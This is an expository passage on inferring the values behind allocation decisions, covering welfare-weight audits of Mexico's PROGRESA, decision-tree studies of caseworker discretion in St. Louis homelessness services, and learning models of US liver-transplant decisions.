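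The model can also work out the ranking that a given set of values implies. If officials had cared only about school attendance, they would have put richer and smaller households first, and expected absences would have fallen from 0.169 to 0.146 days per child per month. If they had cared only about consumption, they would have given more priority to indigenous and poorer households. People who disagree about eligibility points can thus debate which gains matter, and to whom.

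### A revised score and a survey

When the government expanded PROGRESA in 2003, it changed the score to give older and smaller households more priority. The implied weight on indigenous households became slightly positive, at 0.062 (95% interval 0.005 to 0.196). Björkegren and colleagues applied both scores to the same households and used the same predicted gains, so the change of sign must come from the change in the ranking. A mistake in the predicted gains would affect both estimates, so the comparison between them is somewhat more reliable than either one alone.

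In the survey, Björkegren and colleagues asked 429 Mexican residents to choose between households in a series of questions whose terms changed step by step, and inferred the weights from the point at which each respondent switched sides. The median answers implied a weight of 0.065 in favour of indigenous households (95% interval 0.057 to 0.072), whereas the original score implied a weight of 0.174 against them. The other weights are more alike in direction than in size, though the researchers call them similar. The original score's implied weight against households with educated heads is about eleven times the residents', and the residents' weight on income is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

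A ranking based on the residents' answers would have raised expected average consumption by about 1.4% and slightly reduced sick days and absences. People in 2023 were judging a programme that began in the 1990s, so a mismatch doesn't show that officials ignored public opinion at the time.

### How firm is the negative weight?

An earlier draft, *(Machine) Learning what Policymakers Value* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2021), estimated a weight on indigenous households with the opposite sign, +0.116, but the standard error was 0.099, so the true weight could be zero. The draft used 13,438 households, measured consumption in pesos and predicted gains with causal forests, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees to find which kinds of people respond differently. In that analysis indigenous households gained less than others, so favouritism was the natural explanation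 for their higher rank.

Several things changed between the two versions. Causal forests probably aren't the main reason for the reversal, because the published paper repeats its analysis with them and reports similar results. The scale used to measure consumption clearly matters. Suppose two people each gain 30 pesos a month, one starting from 150 pesos and the other from 300. In pesos their gains are equal, so an agency that puts the poorer person first seems to favour the poor. In logarithms the poorer person gains more (0.18 against 0.10), so an agency that favoured neither would also put that person first.

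In the published version, when Björkegren and colleagues measured consumption in pesos, the weight on indigenous households became positive again, but it was much smaller relative to the other weights than the ranking alone would suggest. They defend logarithms by citing a study of self-reported wellbeing in Mexico whose results fit that scale. Choosing a scale still requires judging how one person's extra peso compares with another's. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey, 2024) discusses the same difficulty in studies of price changes, where data on what people buy cannot determine how to add up their utilities without assumptions about how one person's utility compares with another's.

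The sign also turns positive when the model uses only eligibility instead of the full ranking, although the confidence interval then comes close to zero. It is also positive in versions that drop the exclusion restriction and fix the value of a single outcome in advance. In most of these, the weight is still smaller than the raw priority. The evidence that indigenous households were disfavoured is therefore weak. The published abstract's more modest claim, that the programme did not give them a higher welfare weight, is better supported, but it still depends on using logarithms and the full ranking.

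### What the model leaves out

The constant *a* represents the value of inclusion apart from the measured outcomes. In the 2021 draft it was worth 205 pesos, with a standard error of 5,079, and made up 98% of the median household's gain. With a constant that large, predicted benefits explain almost none of the differences in priority between households, and the welfare weights explain nearly all of them. Björkegren and colleagues thought the government might value the transfer for its own sake, or that officials had considered things outside the model, such as food security or politics.

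The published version fixes the constant at 1 and measures the outcome values against it. This makes the results easier to read but moves the uncertainty into the other estimates. On average, the constant now makes up 55% of a household's value and consumption about 45%. In terms of consumption, the constant is worth 0.16 log points, or 23.1 pesos per person a month, compared with an average transfer of 33.9 pesos per person. Given the interval for *b*, it could be worth anywhere from 0.14 to 0.25 log points.

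Unmeasured gains cause a related problem, because the method treats them as absent or worthless. Families may have invested part of the money and benefited years later. If one group did this more than another, and officials had foreseen it, their foresight would look like favouritism in the model's estimates. Björkegren and colleagues suggest testing several sets of outcomes. Their own results were similar as long as consumption was included, but without it the estimates were roughly what the ranking alone shows. The finding about indigenous households therefore depends almost entirely on including consumption.

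The exclusion restriction is also open to doubt here, since the poverty score was partly based on household structure. Björkegren and colleagues reply that officials were unlikely to care about details as fine as the number of older men in a household, and that choosing other characteristics left almost all the results qualitatively unchanged. They accept that someone who can't defend any exclusion should not estimate all the weights together. That person can still assume some of the weights, such as equal concern for every household, and estimate the rest.

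### Did officials expect these gains?

The model uses gains that researchers measured after the programme had begun, whereas officials had built the score to predict poverty. The officials may have had no view, or a mistaken one, about whether indigenous households would gain more. If an official wrongly believed that everyone would gain equally and ranked indigenous households higher, that official intended to favour them, but the audit could still give those households a lower weight.

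Björkegren and colleagues answer that their method finds the values consistent with a policy, which may differ from the values of the people who made it. Officials who are surprised by the implied weights can change the policy, which is a good reason to run an audit before adopting a rule. But this possible difference in values limits what the audit can establish about past motives. To learn what officials expected in 1997, a historian would need memos or minutes from the time.

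Officials may form their expectations from weak evidence. The People Lab's *What policymakers want* (2026) describes an experiment in which policymakers made recommendations after seeing different combinations of facts about a programme. The size of the programme's effect, its context and its feasibility strongly influenced them, but the evaluation method, sample size and statistical significance had little influence. An official who weighs evidence this way might rank people by expected benefit in good faith but estimate that benefit poorly.

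### Evidence about people the programme excludes

A ranking compares people who got something with people who did not, so the method requires an estimate of what the second group would have gained. The 2021 draft therefore requires the experiment to include some people whom the final programme would turn away. PROGRESA's evidence does not meet this condition, so Björkegren and colleagues used the pattern among eligible households to predict gains for the 14% of households that were ineligible. They consider this reasonable if gains vary in the same way in both groups, and they report similar results when they analyse only the ranking of eligible households. Their conclusions cover only poor villages, because the programme operated only there.

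Recipients in PROGRESA villages also shared some of their money with neighbours outside the programme through gifts and loans. This would distort the weights mainly if some kinds of household shared more than others, and we can't tell from the experiment whether they did.

Transplantation is harder because nobody would allocate livers at random to learn who gains most. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that researchers without an experiment could estimate gains from ordinary records or from similar programmes. Errors in those estimates would bias the welfare weights. For example, if a survival model overstated how much older patients gain, a hospital that ranked patients by their true gains would appear to give older patients less weight.

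### The inverse-optimum approach to taxes

Economists had already drawn similar inferences from income taxes. In the inverse-optimum approach, they take the actual tax schedule and find the welfare weights that would make it the best one, reversing the usual method of deriving the best schedule from given weights. Björkegren and colleagues cite Bourguignon and Spadaro (2012) and Hendren (2020), who infer these weights from the cost of moving money between people at different incomes. That cost can exceed the amount recipients get, because taxes and benefits change how much people work and earn.

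Suppose that getting one more dollar to low earners would cost high earners $1.50. If the government has chosen the best tax schedule by its own priorities, it must value a dollar to a low earner at exactly 1.5 times a dollar to a high earner. With a higher ratio it would redistribute more, and with a lower one, less. Taxes can yield an exact ratio because the government can adjust the amounts in small steps. PROGRESA's ranking decided only who came before whom, so each comparison gives a limit on the ratio, like the 0.4 for groups X and Y. Björkegren and colleagues show how to extend their method to payments of varying size, which can again yield an exact ratio.

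The tax studies cover one characteristic, income before tax, and one outcome, consumption after tax. The PROGRESA method handles several of each, so it can separate indigenous status from poverty, and consumption from health, but it needs much more evidence about who gains what. Saez and Stantcheva (2016) extended the tax approach differently, by letting welfare weights reflect popular ideas of fairness.

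A related measure allows comparisons between very different programmes. *A Unified Welfare Analysis of Government Policies* (Hendren and Sprung-Keyser, 2020) examined 133 US policy changes and divided recipients' willingness to pay for each by its net cost to the government. A government might know that one programme is worth $1 to its recipients per dollar of net cost, and that another is worth $2.50 to different people. If it funds the first instead of the second, its choice makes sense only if it values a dollar to the first group at least 2.5 times as much as a dollar to the second. But willingness to pay depends partly on what people can afford, so it can understate how much poorer people gain. If the first group is poorer, some of the apparent favouritism may only correct for this.

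## What unwritten rules do caseworkers follow, and when do they depart from them?

Many welfare agencies never make a ranking from which researchers could estimate weights. A homelessness service may record only what each household received and have no written priority rule to compare it with. Researchers then have to infer a baseline rule from the decisions.

### Finding a rule of thumb

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction. To build one, a computer tries many possible questions and keeps those that divide the cases into the most uniform groups. Gini impurity, a common measure of how mixed a group is, equals 2*q*(1 − *q*) when there are two possible outcomes and *q* is the share of the group that had one of them. It is 0 if every case had the same outcome and 0.5 if the group is evenly split.

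In the hospital's log of ten decisions, the organ went to the sicker patient eight times, so the impurity starts at 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.32. The tree could first ask whether the sicker patient led by two points or less. That is true of decisions 4, 5 and 9, two of which favoured the less sick patient, and the split lowers the average impurity to 0.13. It is better to ask whether the sicker patient lived more than 100 miles farther away. That is true only of decisions 5 and 9, which both went to the less sick patient, so both groups are uniform and the impurity falls to zero. The resulting rule is "sickest first, unless the sicker patient lives over 100 miles farther away". Any cutoff between 90 and 165 miles would fit these decisions equally well. The staff may also have cared about near-ties in urgency, but the tree stops after one question because the impurity is already zero.

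Trees suit rules with cutoffs, such as the old lung zones, which the straight-line formula blurred. But a tree with enough questions can fit almost any log, and nobody could remember such a tree as a rule of thumb. *Decision Trees with Short Explainable Rules* (Souza, Cicalese and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with an algorithm that favours trees that need few attributes to explain a classification. In their tests on 20 real datasets, it was about as accurate as CART, a standard tree-building method.

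Lipsky's theory predicts that overworked staff will take shortcuts, so we might expect caseworkers to use short rules. *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* (Moon, Das and colleagues, 2025) reports this in Toronto, where frontline workers had standard procedures but also used rules of thumb to cope with uncertainty, scarce resources and clients who were reluctant to share information.

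### The St. Louis records

*Discretionary Trees* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2023) looked for unwritten rules in the records of 75 agencies in St. Louis, Missouri, from 2007 to 2014. The data covered 12,715 households entering the homelessness system for the first time. Caseworkers had no explicit formula for setting priorities at the time, and weighed how vulnerable a household was against how much it was likely to benefit.

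Each household received one of four kinds of help: prevention, emergency shelter, rapid rehousing or transitional housing. Transitional housing is scarcer and more intensive than emergency shelter, and generally does more to keep households from returning to homelessness. For each kind of help, Pokharel and colleagues built a decision tree that predicted who would receive it after at most four questions. The trees could use 34 characteristics, including age, sex, race, income, disability, previous residence and calls to the city's homelessness hotline.

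They also fitted boosted trees, a more complex model that adds up the predictions of many small trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. If the boosted trees predict well where the short tree fails, caseworkers must be following patterns too complicated for a few questions to capture.

The table compares the models by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen household that received the help than to a randomly chosen household that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

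| Help received | Households | AUC, short tree | AUC, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency shelter | 4,441 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Transitional housing | 2,451 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Rapid rehousing | 846 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Prevention | 4,977 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The short tree for transitional housing had two main rules. Households headed by a man went there if his income was at most $666.50 a month and he either had called the hotline before or was under 23. Households headed by a woman went there if she was under 19. For emergency shelter, one basic rule covered households headed by women who had called the hotline often relative to how long they had waited. These households went to a shelter unless they earned more than $1,826 a month and had come from an unsubsidized rental.

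### The households that did not fit

A household could match more than one tree, so Pokharel and colleagues used the most confident prediction for each household. The predictions agreed with 9,481 of 12,546 placements. They call the other 3,065, or 24%, discretion.

Some of these mismatches may have arisen simply because a programme was unavailable. Rapid rehousing and prevention were available for only part of the period because they depended on federal money from the 2009 stimulus law. The trees did not use the date, so a tree could predict a programme that did not exist when the household asked for help. Pokharel and colleagues avoided this problem in their main analysis by concentrating on the 1,437 mismatches between emergency shelter and transitional housing.

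They measured each household's vulnerability with a score they built to resemble the VI-SPDAT, which US services adopted soon afterwards and have since begun to drop. For benefit, they used a statistical model from their earlier work to estimate the chance that a household would return to homelessness after each kind of help. The benefit of transitional housing is then

$$\text{benefit} = P(\text{return} \mid \text{shelter}) - P(\text{return} \mid \text{transitional housing})$$

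For example, if a household had a 40% chance of returning after a shelter stay and a 25% chance after transitional housing, its benefit would be 15 percentage points.

Pokharel and colleagues judged whether the departures were unusual by drawing 1,000 random groups of the same size from all households with the same predicted placement and comparing the averages.

| Predicted | Received | Households | Vulnerability against random groups | Benefit against random groups |
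|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelter | Transitional housing | 688 | Lower | Higher |
| Transitional housing | Shelter | 749 | Lower | No clear difference (34th percentile) |

They concluded that caseworkers make the standard decision for the most vulnerable households and use discretion with the others in a way that improves outcomes. The averages don't quite support the first claim. Households for which caseworkers departed from the standard decision were less vulnerable on average, but many of them could still have been very vulnerable.

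Neither greatest need nor largest gain explains the caseworkers' decisions about both groups. Caseworkers who put need first would send less vulnerable households to shelter when transitional housing was short, which fits the 749. But they would also give any extra places to the most vulnerable households in the shelter group, and the 688 who received them were less vulnerable than average. Caseworkers who wanted the largest gain would choose households like the 688, but they would also take places away from those who stood to gain least, and the 749 were not noticeably low in estimated benefit.

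Both measures have weaknesses. The vulnerability score gives a point to any household whose previous residence was not a shelter, transitional housing or a "safe haven". In the original VI-SPDAT, this type of question identifies people sleeping outdoors, but in the St. Louis version a household coming from a rented flat also gets the point. The benefit estimates come from households that caseworkers had placed, not from an experiment. If caseworkers chose people who seemed motivated for transitional housing, and the records did not mention motivation, the estimates would attribute some of the effect of motivation to the housing and overstate the benefit for households with similar records.

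### What the short tree misses

No written formula existed, so "discretion" here means whatever a tree of depth four fails to predict, and the amount depends on the depth chosen. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) tested several depths in *Budgeting Discretion*, a later paper on the same service. Among households whose predicted and actual placements were both shelter or transitional housing, the share of departures was 23.4% at depth two, 21.3% at depth four and 19.7% at depth six. The pattern of vulnerability and benefit stayed the same at every depth they tested.

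No independent record of the caseworkers' routine exists, and Pokharel and colleagues accept that they can't estimate how many apparent departures are really the tree's errors. They are somewhat reassured that ten refits of the tree gave nearly identical predictions. This shows that the method is stable, but it could still make the same errors in every refit.

The boosted trees are their main evidence that caseworkers were consistent even when they departed from the short rules. But with the boosted trees as the baseline, the share of departures is still 18.8%, only about an eighth lower than with the depth-four trees. If most departures followed complicated but regular patterns, the more complex model should have predicted many more of them. The high AUCs are compatible with this small drop because each compares one kind of help with all the others. A model for shelter can score well by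 separating shelter households from the 4,977 who received prevention, which is much easier than separating them from those who went into transitional housing.

The records may also make the decisions look more predictable than they were. One of the 34 characteristics is the number of days between a household's first hotline call and its placement, and another is the number of calls divided by that wait. A household that gets a shelter bed the same day has a short wait because it got the bed, so the models are partly predicting the decision from one of its results. The "urgency" in the short rule for shelter may therefore partly reflect how quickly shelter placements happen.

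Decisions can be perfectly predictable and still be unfair. Pokharel and colleagues argue that consistency should ease concerns about procedural justice because similar cases seem to get similar treatment, but this depends on which cases count as similar. Under the short rules, a 21-year-old man with an income of $500 a month would go into transitional housing and a 21-year-old woman with the same income would not. An agency that always did this would be consistent. Pokharel and colleagues suggest that men may have had more problems such as addiction or disability. More of the available places may also have been for men, in which case the rule would reflect the supply of housing rather than the caseworkers' priorities.

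### When overrides are limited

A caseworker who departs from the routine to give one household a place in transitional housing has one fewer place for the next. Pokharel and colleagues (2026) modelled this problem mathematically. In each period, two households arrive and there is one place. The default rule gives it to the worse-off household. The caseworker can override the rule in favour of the other household, but only a limited number of times.

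An override is worth using only if the better-off household would gain more from the place. The gain from overriding is

$$\Delta = \max(I_{\text{better off}} - I_{\text{worse off}},\ 0)$$

where *I* is how much the place would improve a household's welfare. When improvements do not depend on need, the default is already the better choice half the time, and Δ is zero.

The difficulty is whether to use an override now or save it. Dynamic programming solves such problems by starting from the last period and working backwards. Let *W*(*n*, *k*) be the most that *k* overrides can be expected to add over *n* remaining periods. Then

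$$W(n,k) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left\{W(n-1,k),\ \Delta + W(n-1,k-1)\right\}\right]$$

The first option is to save the override and carry all *k* into the next period. The second is to take the gain and carry one fewer. With no periods or no overrides left, *W* is zero. The best policy is therefore to override when the gain is positive and

$$\Delta \ge W(n-1,k) - W(n-1,k-1)$$

The right-hand side is the threshold, which is what one more override would be worth later. It falls when time is running out or the caseworker has many overrides left.

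Suppose there are two periods and one override, and the extra months of stable housing a household would gain from the place follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10, so small improvements are common and large ones rare. In half of all periods, an override gains nothing. In the other half, it gains 10 months on average, because the difference between two exponential improvements, when positive, has the same distribution as the improvements themselves. An override saved for the second period is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 months, which is the threshold in the first period.

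In the first period, a caseworker should use the override only for a gain above 5 months. The chance of such a gain is 0.5 × *e*^−0.5, or 30%. The other 70% of the time, the caseworker still has the override in the second period and should use it for any gain. This policy adds about 8.0 months on average over both periods, compared with 7.5 from using the override at the first opportunity, however small the gain.

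If every improvement were three times as large, the threshold would rise to 15 months, but the caseworker would still override in the first period 30% of the time. Pokharel and colleagues prove that, for any number of periods and overrides, how often the best policy uses an override depends on the shape of the distribution of improvements and not on their size. They call this behavioural invariance. Adding the same amount to every improvement doesn't affect the decision because the amount cancels out when the caseworker compares two households. Multiplying every improvement by the same positive number scales the gain from acting now and the value of waiting equally.

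The shape of the distribution of gains matters because rare, very large gains make it worthwhile to wait. Pokharel and colleagues compared two distributions from the same family, both with an average gain of 1. In the first period, the threshold for overriding was 0.58 for the distribution with more extreme values and 0.37 for the other, so a gain of 0.5 would justify an override only under the second. The chance of overriding in that period was 28% with the more extreme distribution and 33% with the other.

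This makes the frequency of departures a poor guide to how much a caseworker thinks is at stake. Two caseworkers could override equally often even if one typically gained a family a week of housing and the other gained a year. The model also assumes that caseworkers override to increase total welfare, so a good fit with the records would not be evidence that this was their motive.

### Vacancies and Mondays

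Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with practice by counting daily departures in the St. Louis records from 2008 to 2014, using the same depth-four trees. They estimated vacancies roughly from the number of households that had left each kind of accommodation in the previous seven days, and allowed for recent placements, the month, holidays and the day of the week.

The table shows how the odds of a departure changed when the number of exits was one standard deviation higher.

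| Exits in the previous week | Odds of moving up to transitional housing | Odds of moving down to shelter |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7 more from shelters | 16% lower | 16% higher |
| 4.4 more from transitional housing | 10% higher | 19% lower |

Departures shifted towards whichever accommodation had recently lost residents, although the 10% figure could be due to chance. The effects are moderate. If a third of the households that the tree would assign to transitional housing normally went to a shelter, a 19% drop in the odds would reduce that share to about 29%.

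The results are less certain when exits are counted over the previous full calendar week instead of the previous seven days. Upward moves are still clearly rarer after more shelter exits, but both associations with downward moves shrink enough that chance could explain them. A vacancy several days old may already have been filled, which would weaken the association, but the records don't show whether this is the reason.

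Departures also varied by day of the week and by month. The odds of a departure were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and 24% lower at weekends. Compared with October, when the federal fiscal year begins, the odds were 30% lower in November, 41% lower in December and 29% lower in June. Pokharel and colleagues note that this pattern resembles their model's behaviour when very large gains are rare and there is little reason to save overrides.

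The resemblance is loose. In their two-period example with few extreme gains, the caseworker uses the override almost equally often in each period when it would help (66% and 67%). The rate is higher in the first period only when improvements are nearly identical (69% against 66%). Pokharel and colleagues also offer an ordinary explanation for Mondays. Households that have waited through a weekend may be in worse shape, so caseworkers see more cases that the usual rule does not suit.

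They looked for budgeting over the fiscal year by testing whether departures became more sensitive to the remaining vacancies as the year went on. They found no evidence of it and treat the calendar results as descriptive.

### Do departures express moral judgment?

The link with vacancies weakens the case for treating each departure as a moral judgment, because a caseworker with fixed priorities can produce the same pattern. Suppose ten households arrive each week and the caseworker always gives transitional housing to the neediest. Two places are free in the first week and four in the second. A tree that uses the households' characteristics but not the number of vacancies might predict transitional housing for the three neediest each week. In the first week the third-neediest household goes to a shelter, counted as a move down. In the second week the fourth-neediest gets transitional housing,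 counted as a move up. Both moves look like discretion in the data, although the caseworker followed the same rule both weeks.

Comparing households with the same predicted placement does not rule out this mechanical effect, although Pokharel and colleagues cite that comparison as evidence that their vacancy results go beyond it. The third household in the example has the same prediction in both weeks, and only the number of free places determines where it goes. To rule out the effect, researchers would need a baseline that accounts for the places open each day and the other households waiting for them.

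Vacancies are unlikely to explain all the departures in St. Louis. In the example, the household that moves up is needier than the others in the shelter group, but the 688 who moved up in St. Louis were less vulnerable than average and had higher estimated benefits. Caseworkers or their agencies seem to have been selecting which households moved up.

That selection could reflect a moral view that scarce places should go where they do the most good. It could also reflect agencies' interests. Pokharel and colleagues note that funders often judge agencies by how many households stay housed, which could give agencies a reason to choose promising households whatever their staff believed about fairness. Some transitional housing programmes may also have refused people with severe addiction or mental illness, leaving the caseworker with no choice. Placement records alone can't distinguish these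 explanations. Case notes written at the time might, if they recorded which places the caseworker considered and why the household did not get the usual one.

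## How can a record show that decision-makers changed their practice?

The decision trees for St. Louis treated seven years of placements as if caseworkers had followed one routine throughout. Over a long record, practice often changes because institutions rewrite their rules and staff learn from experience. One set of weights then describes an average of several practices, which may not match any practice that people actually followed.

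Suppose a hospital allocates 100 organs, each time choosing between a sicker patient and one who has waited longer. It gives the first 50 to the patient who has waited longer, then adopts a new rule and gives the next 50 to the sicker patient. Because the sicker patient gets the organ half the time, a logit model gives sickness a weight of zero, as if the hospital had tossed a coin. After another 150 choices under the new rule, the sicker patient would have received 200 of 250 organs, and the weight would be 1.39. The hospital followed a strict rule for every choice, but the estimate depends on when the researcher stopped collecting data.

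A researcher who knows the date of the new rule can estimate separate weights for the decisions before and after it. This is harder when practice changes gradually or nobody recorded the date, and each split of the record leaves fewer decisions for estimating each set of weights.

### Copying decisions and explaining them

Computer scientists call a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation a "policy". The simplest way to learn one from records is to train a model to predict what the decision-maker did. *How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?* (2024) notes that this method has several names, including behaviour cloning and propensity estimation.

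Inverse policy learning instead uses the recorded situations and actions to infer the aims or beliefs that would have produced those actions. Suppose two surgeons both refuse livers from donors over 70. One believes these livers usually fail, while the other expects them to last ten years but thinks that is too short to justify the operation. A model that copies their decisions would treat the surgeons as identical. But if a study showed that the livers do last ten years, only the first surgeon would have a reason to start accepting them.

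Inverse reinforcement learning, the best-known form of this approach, usually assumes that the decision-maker already knows what each action leads to and pursues one fixed aim, which rules out learning on the job.

### How inverse contextual bandits work

*Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2022) models a decision-maker who is still learning. "Bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", a name for a slot machine. A gambler has to find out which machine pays best while playing them. In a contextual bandit problem, the gambler also has some information about each machine before each play. In transplantation, a clinician has facts about each patient and learns from experience how much each fact matters.

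The model assumes that each decision has five steps:

1. An organ arrives. A list of numbers, *x_a*, describes each waiting patient *a* and how well the organ suits them.
2. The clinician has a belief about how much each characteristic affects the result. The belief consists of a best guess for each weight and a measure of how unsure she is.
3. She draws one set of weights, ρ, at random from that belief. When she is unsure, the draws vary widely, so she sometimes tries a choice that her best guess would not favour.
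4. She scores each patient with those weights and usually picks a high scorer.
5. She sees how well the choice turned out and updates her belief.

The fourth step uses the same logit formula as the ranking models, except that it first multiplies every score by a number α. The larger α is, the more consistently the clinician picks the highest scorer. With a single characteristic *x*, the update in the fifth step is

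$$\frac{1}{s_{\text{new}}^2} = \frac{1}{s^2} + \frac{x^2}{\sigma^2}, \qquad m_{\text{new}} = s_{\text{new}}^2\left(\frac{m}{s^2} + \frac{r\,x}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where *m* is her best guess of the weight, *s*² is her uncertainty about it, *r* is the result and σ² is how much results vary by chance.

Suppose the characteristic is how well the organ matches the patient. Her best guess of its weight is 1, and *s*² and σ² are both 1. She gives an organ to a patient with a match of 2, so she expects a result of 2, but the result is 4, which suggests a weight of 2. Her uncertainty falls to 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, and her best guess rises to 0.2 × (1 + 8), or 1.8. An identical second result would raise it only to 1.89, because she is surer of her guess. If α is 1 and she acts on her best guess, her chance of choosing a patient with a match of 2 over one with a match of 1 rises from 73% to 86% after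 the first result.

The researcher has records of the patients and the choices, but not of the clinician's beliefs or her view of the results. To estimate what is missing, Hüyük and colleagues start with a guess about the true weights and the clinician's initial belief. A computer generates many sequences of results and beliefs that could have led to the recorded choices, favouring those that explain the choices well. Hüyük and colleagues then revise the guess to make those sequences more probable, and repeat the process.

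Hüyük and colleagues also offer a version without the update rule, which they used on real transplant records. It assumes only that the weights at each decision equal the previous ones plus a small random change, so a large shift can be established only over a run of decisions. This version needs no information about results, and it would fit equally well if clinicians had learned nothing and were following new orders. Its output is therefore better described as a set of drifting priorities than as a history of beliefs.

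### Liver transplants from 1995 to 2020

US liver allocation adopted MELD, the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, in 2002. Before that, according to Hüyük and colleagues, waiting time was the dominant factor. MELD combines three blood tests: creatinine, which rises when the kidneys fail; INR, which rises when blood is slow to clot; and bilirubin, a pigment that builds up when the liver can't clear it. Apart from a constant, the score is

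$$9.57\ln(\text{creatinine}) + 11.2\ln(\text{INR}) + 3.78\ln(\text{bilirubin})$$

Doubling a patient's INR therefore adds 7.8 points, doubling creatinine adds 6.6 and doubling bilirubin adds only 2.6.

The OPTN data covered 308,912 patients registered between 1995 and 2020. Hüyük and colleagues kept 31,059 adults who had received a liver from an adult donor and had complete records, then drew 2,500 donor arrivals at random. For each arrival they compared the recipient with two other patients on the waiting list at the time. The model used eight characteristics: the three blood tests, age, dialysis, life support, blood-type mismatch and the difference in weight between donor and patient.

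INR and creatinine were the least important of the eight in 2000. Their importance rose greatly after 2002, fell somewhat towards the end of the decade and rose again from 2015. Hüyük and colleagues match each change to a known event. The MELD formula came into use in 2002. Hospitals then obtained more and more exceptions to it, for example for patients with liver cancer, and in 2015 a cap limited the points that an exception could give. The model had no information about these dates, so the match is evidence that the method can detect a change in practice.

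It is weaker evidence about clinicians, because who receives a liver depends on the computer's ranking as well as on hospitals' decisions to accept or refuse. The new ranking alone could have produced the rise after 2002, even if every hospital had kept judging offers as before. The eight characteristics also leave out waiting time, the factor MELD was meant to replace, so the model could not show that factor's decline. "Importance" is a characteristic's share of all the weights, so INR's importance can fall when the weight on age rises, even if its own weight stays the same.

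Bilirubin fits this explanation less well because, although it is part of MELD, its importance did not rise until 2008. Hüyük and colleagues suggest that its small coefficient hid its effect until patients on the list became sicker. That may be right, but they thought of it after seeing the result, and they warn against running the method on a data set and then explaining whatever trends appear. They recommend stating in advance which change to look for and when.

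### Tests on simulated clinicians

Nobody knows the true weights behind the real decisions, so Hüyük and colleagues measured accuracy on simulated clinicians who chose among real patients. Each simulation used 500 organ arrivals. The table gives the average error, where error is the sum of the differences between the estimated and true weights.

| Simulated clinician | One fixed set of weights | Five periods fitted separately | Model with belief updates | Model with drifting weights |
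|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never changed | 0.252 | 0.294 | 0.120 | 0.201 |
| Learned from results by the update rule | 0.206 | 0.369 | 0.140 | 0.178 |
| Changed all at once, halfway through | 0.262 | 0.333 | 0.234 | 0.150 |
| Changed steadily | 0.165 | 0.289 | 0.153 | 0.134 |

Splitting the record into five periods did worse than ignoring the change, because each period had too few decisions. The drifting model performed best on the sudden change, although it assumes that change is gradual.

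The drifting model isn't always more accurate. In another test, the simulated clinicians used the squares of three characteristics, which none of the models allowed for. For a clinician who never changed, the error was 0.125 with fixed weights and 0.278 with drifting ones, so a flexible model can find change where there is none. Hüyük and colleagues also simulated hospitals that adopted MELD and later abandoned it. The drifting model's error was 0.308, practically the same as the 0.310 of an existing method that searches for the dates of sudden breaks.

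The usual check on real data is to hide some decisions and see whether the model predicts them. Hüyük and colleagues could not do this, because removing decisions from the sequence would distort the path they were trying to recover.

### Learning from a refused offer

*Inverse Online Learning* (Chan, Curth and van der Schaar, 2022) studied whether transplant centres accepted the livers they were offered. These decisions are closer to clinical judgment than who finally received the organ. The model also uses the outcomes of past decisions, measured by patient survival time.

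They assume that a centre accepts an offer when it believes that the patient will do better with the organ than without it. The perceived benefit of offer *t* is a weighted sum of facts about the patient and the organ, and it determines the chance of acceptance:

$$\tau_t = \omega_t \cdot x_t, \qquad P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\tau_t - \beta)}}$$

An offer has an even chance of acceptance when its perceived benefit equals the threshold β. The weights ω_t can change with every offer. They come from a "memory", a set of numbers that a neural network revises after each offer using the previous memory, the facts of the case, the decision and the outcome. Hüyük and colleagues' update rule describes an ideal learner, whereas this network can also represent someone who overreacts to a recent death.

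MELD was the main consideration when it was introduced, but its weight then fell before levelling off. Chan and colleagues think clinicians grew reluctant to rely on a single score, and some refused livers for very sick patients in the hope of a better match. They also found that a bad outcome after a refusal moved a centre's decision boundary further towards acceptance than a good outcome did, making the centre less likely to refuse the next offer.

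Chan and colleagues tested the model on decisions kept out of the training data. Its AUC was 0.824, against 0.803 for a neural network that copied decisions without tracking changes and 0.798 for a fixed set of weights. They attribute the improvement to adaptation over time. However, fixed weights did nearly as well, and including past decisions can also improve predictions because they reflect how choosy a centre is, even if the centre never adapts.

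The finding about bad outcomes has a timing problem. The network receives the patient's survival time before the next offer, but the staff may not learn it for years. Chan and colleagues reply that the strongest signal is usually a death soon after the decision, which staff would know about. Even so, a run of deaths might only mean that a centre's patients had become sicker, which would give the centre a reason to accept more offers whatever it had learned. A better test would take centres with similar patients and offers, and compare those that had just lost a patient after a refusal with those that had not.

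### Values, beliefs or patients?

The blood tests used in MELD gained importance after 2002 in one study, while the MELD score lost importance from the same year in the other. Both results can be true. Once the computer ranked patients by MELD, high scorers received more of the organs. They also received more of the offers, so the score may have become less useful for deciding between offers. Clinicians were now considering a different mix of patients, which alone could change the estimated weights.

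The organs offered have also changed. Ashlagi and Roth (2026) describe a large increase in the recovery of marginal-quality organs and more offers per organ. Suppose a centre accepts 60% of good organs and 20% of marginal ones. If the share of marginal organs among its offers rises from 20% to 50%, its acceptance rate falls from 52% to 40%, although its standards are the same. A model that includes organ quality can account for this, but if the record measures quality badly, a researcher may wrongly infer from the model that the centre became more cautious. The researcher can check by applying the weights from each period to the same set of cases, much as Björkegren and colleagues applied two poverty scores to the same Mexican households. Any difference in the results then comes from the weights, though poor measurement of quality could still have distorted them.

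Changes in values and beliefs are harder to tell apart, for the same reason that a ranking alone can't separate welfare weights from expected gains. A clinician's weight on a characteristic doubles whether she comes to expect twice as many extra years of life from it or to value each of those years twice as much. If she came to value everyone's years twice as much, all her weights would double, which looks the same in a logit model as choosing more consistently. When only one weight changes, a new belief about that characteristic is a natural explanation, but she may instead have changed how much she values the years of patients who have it.

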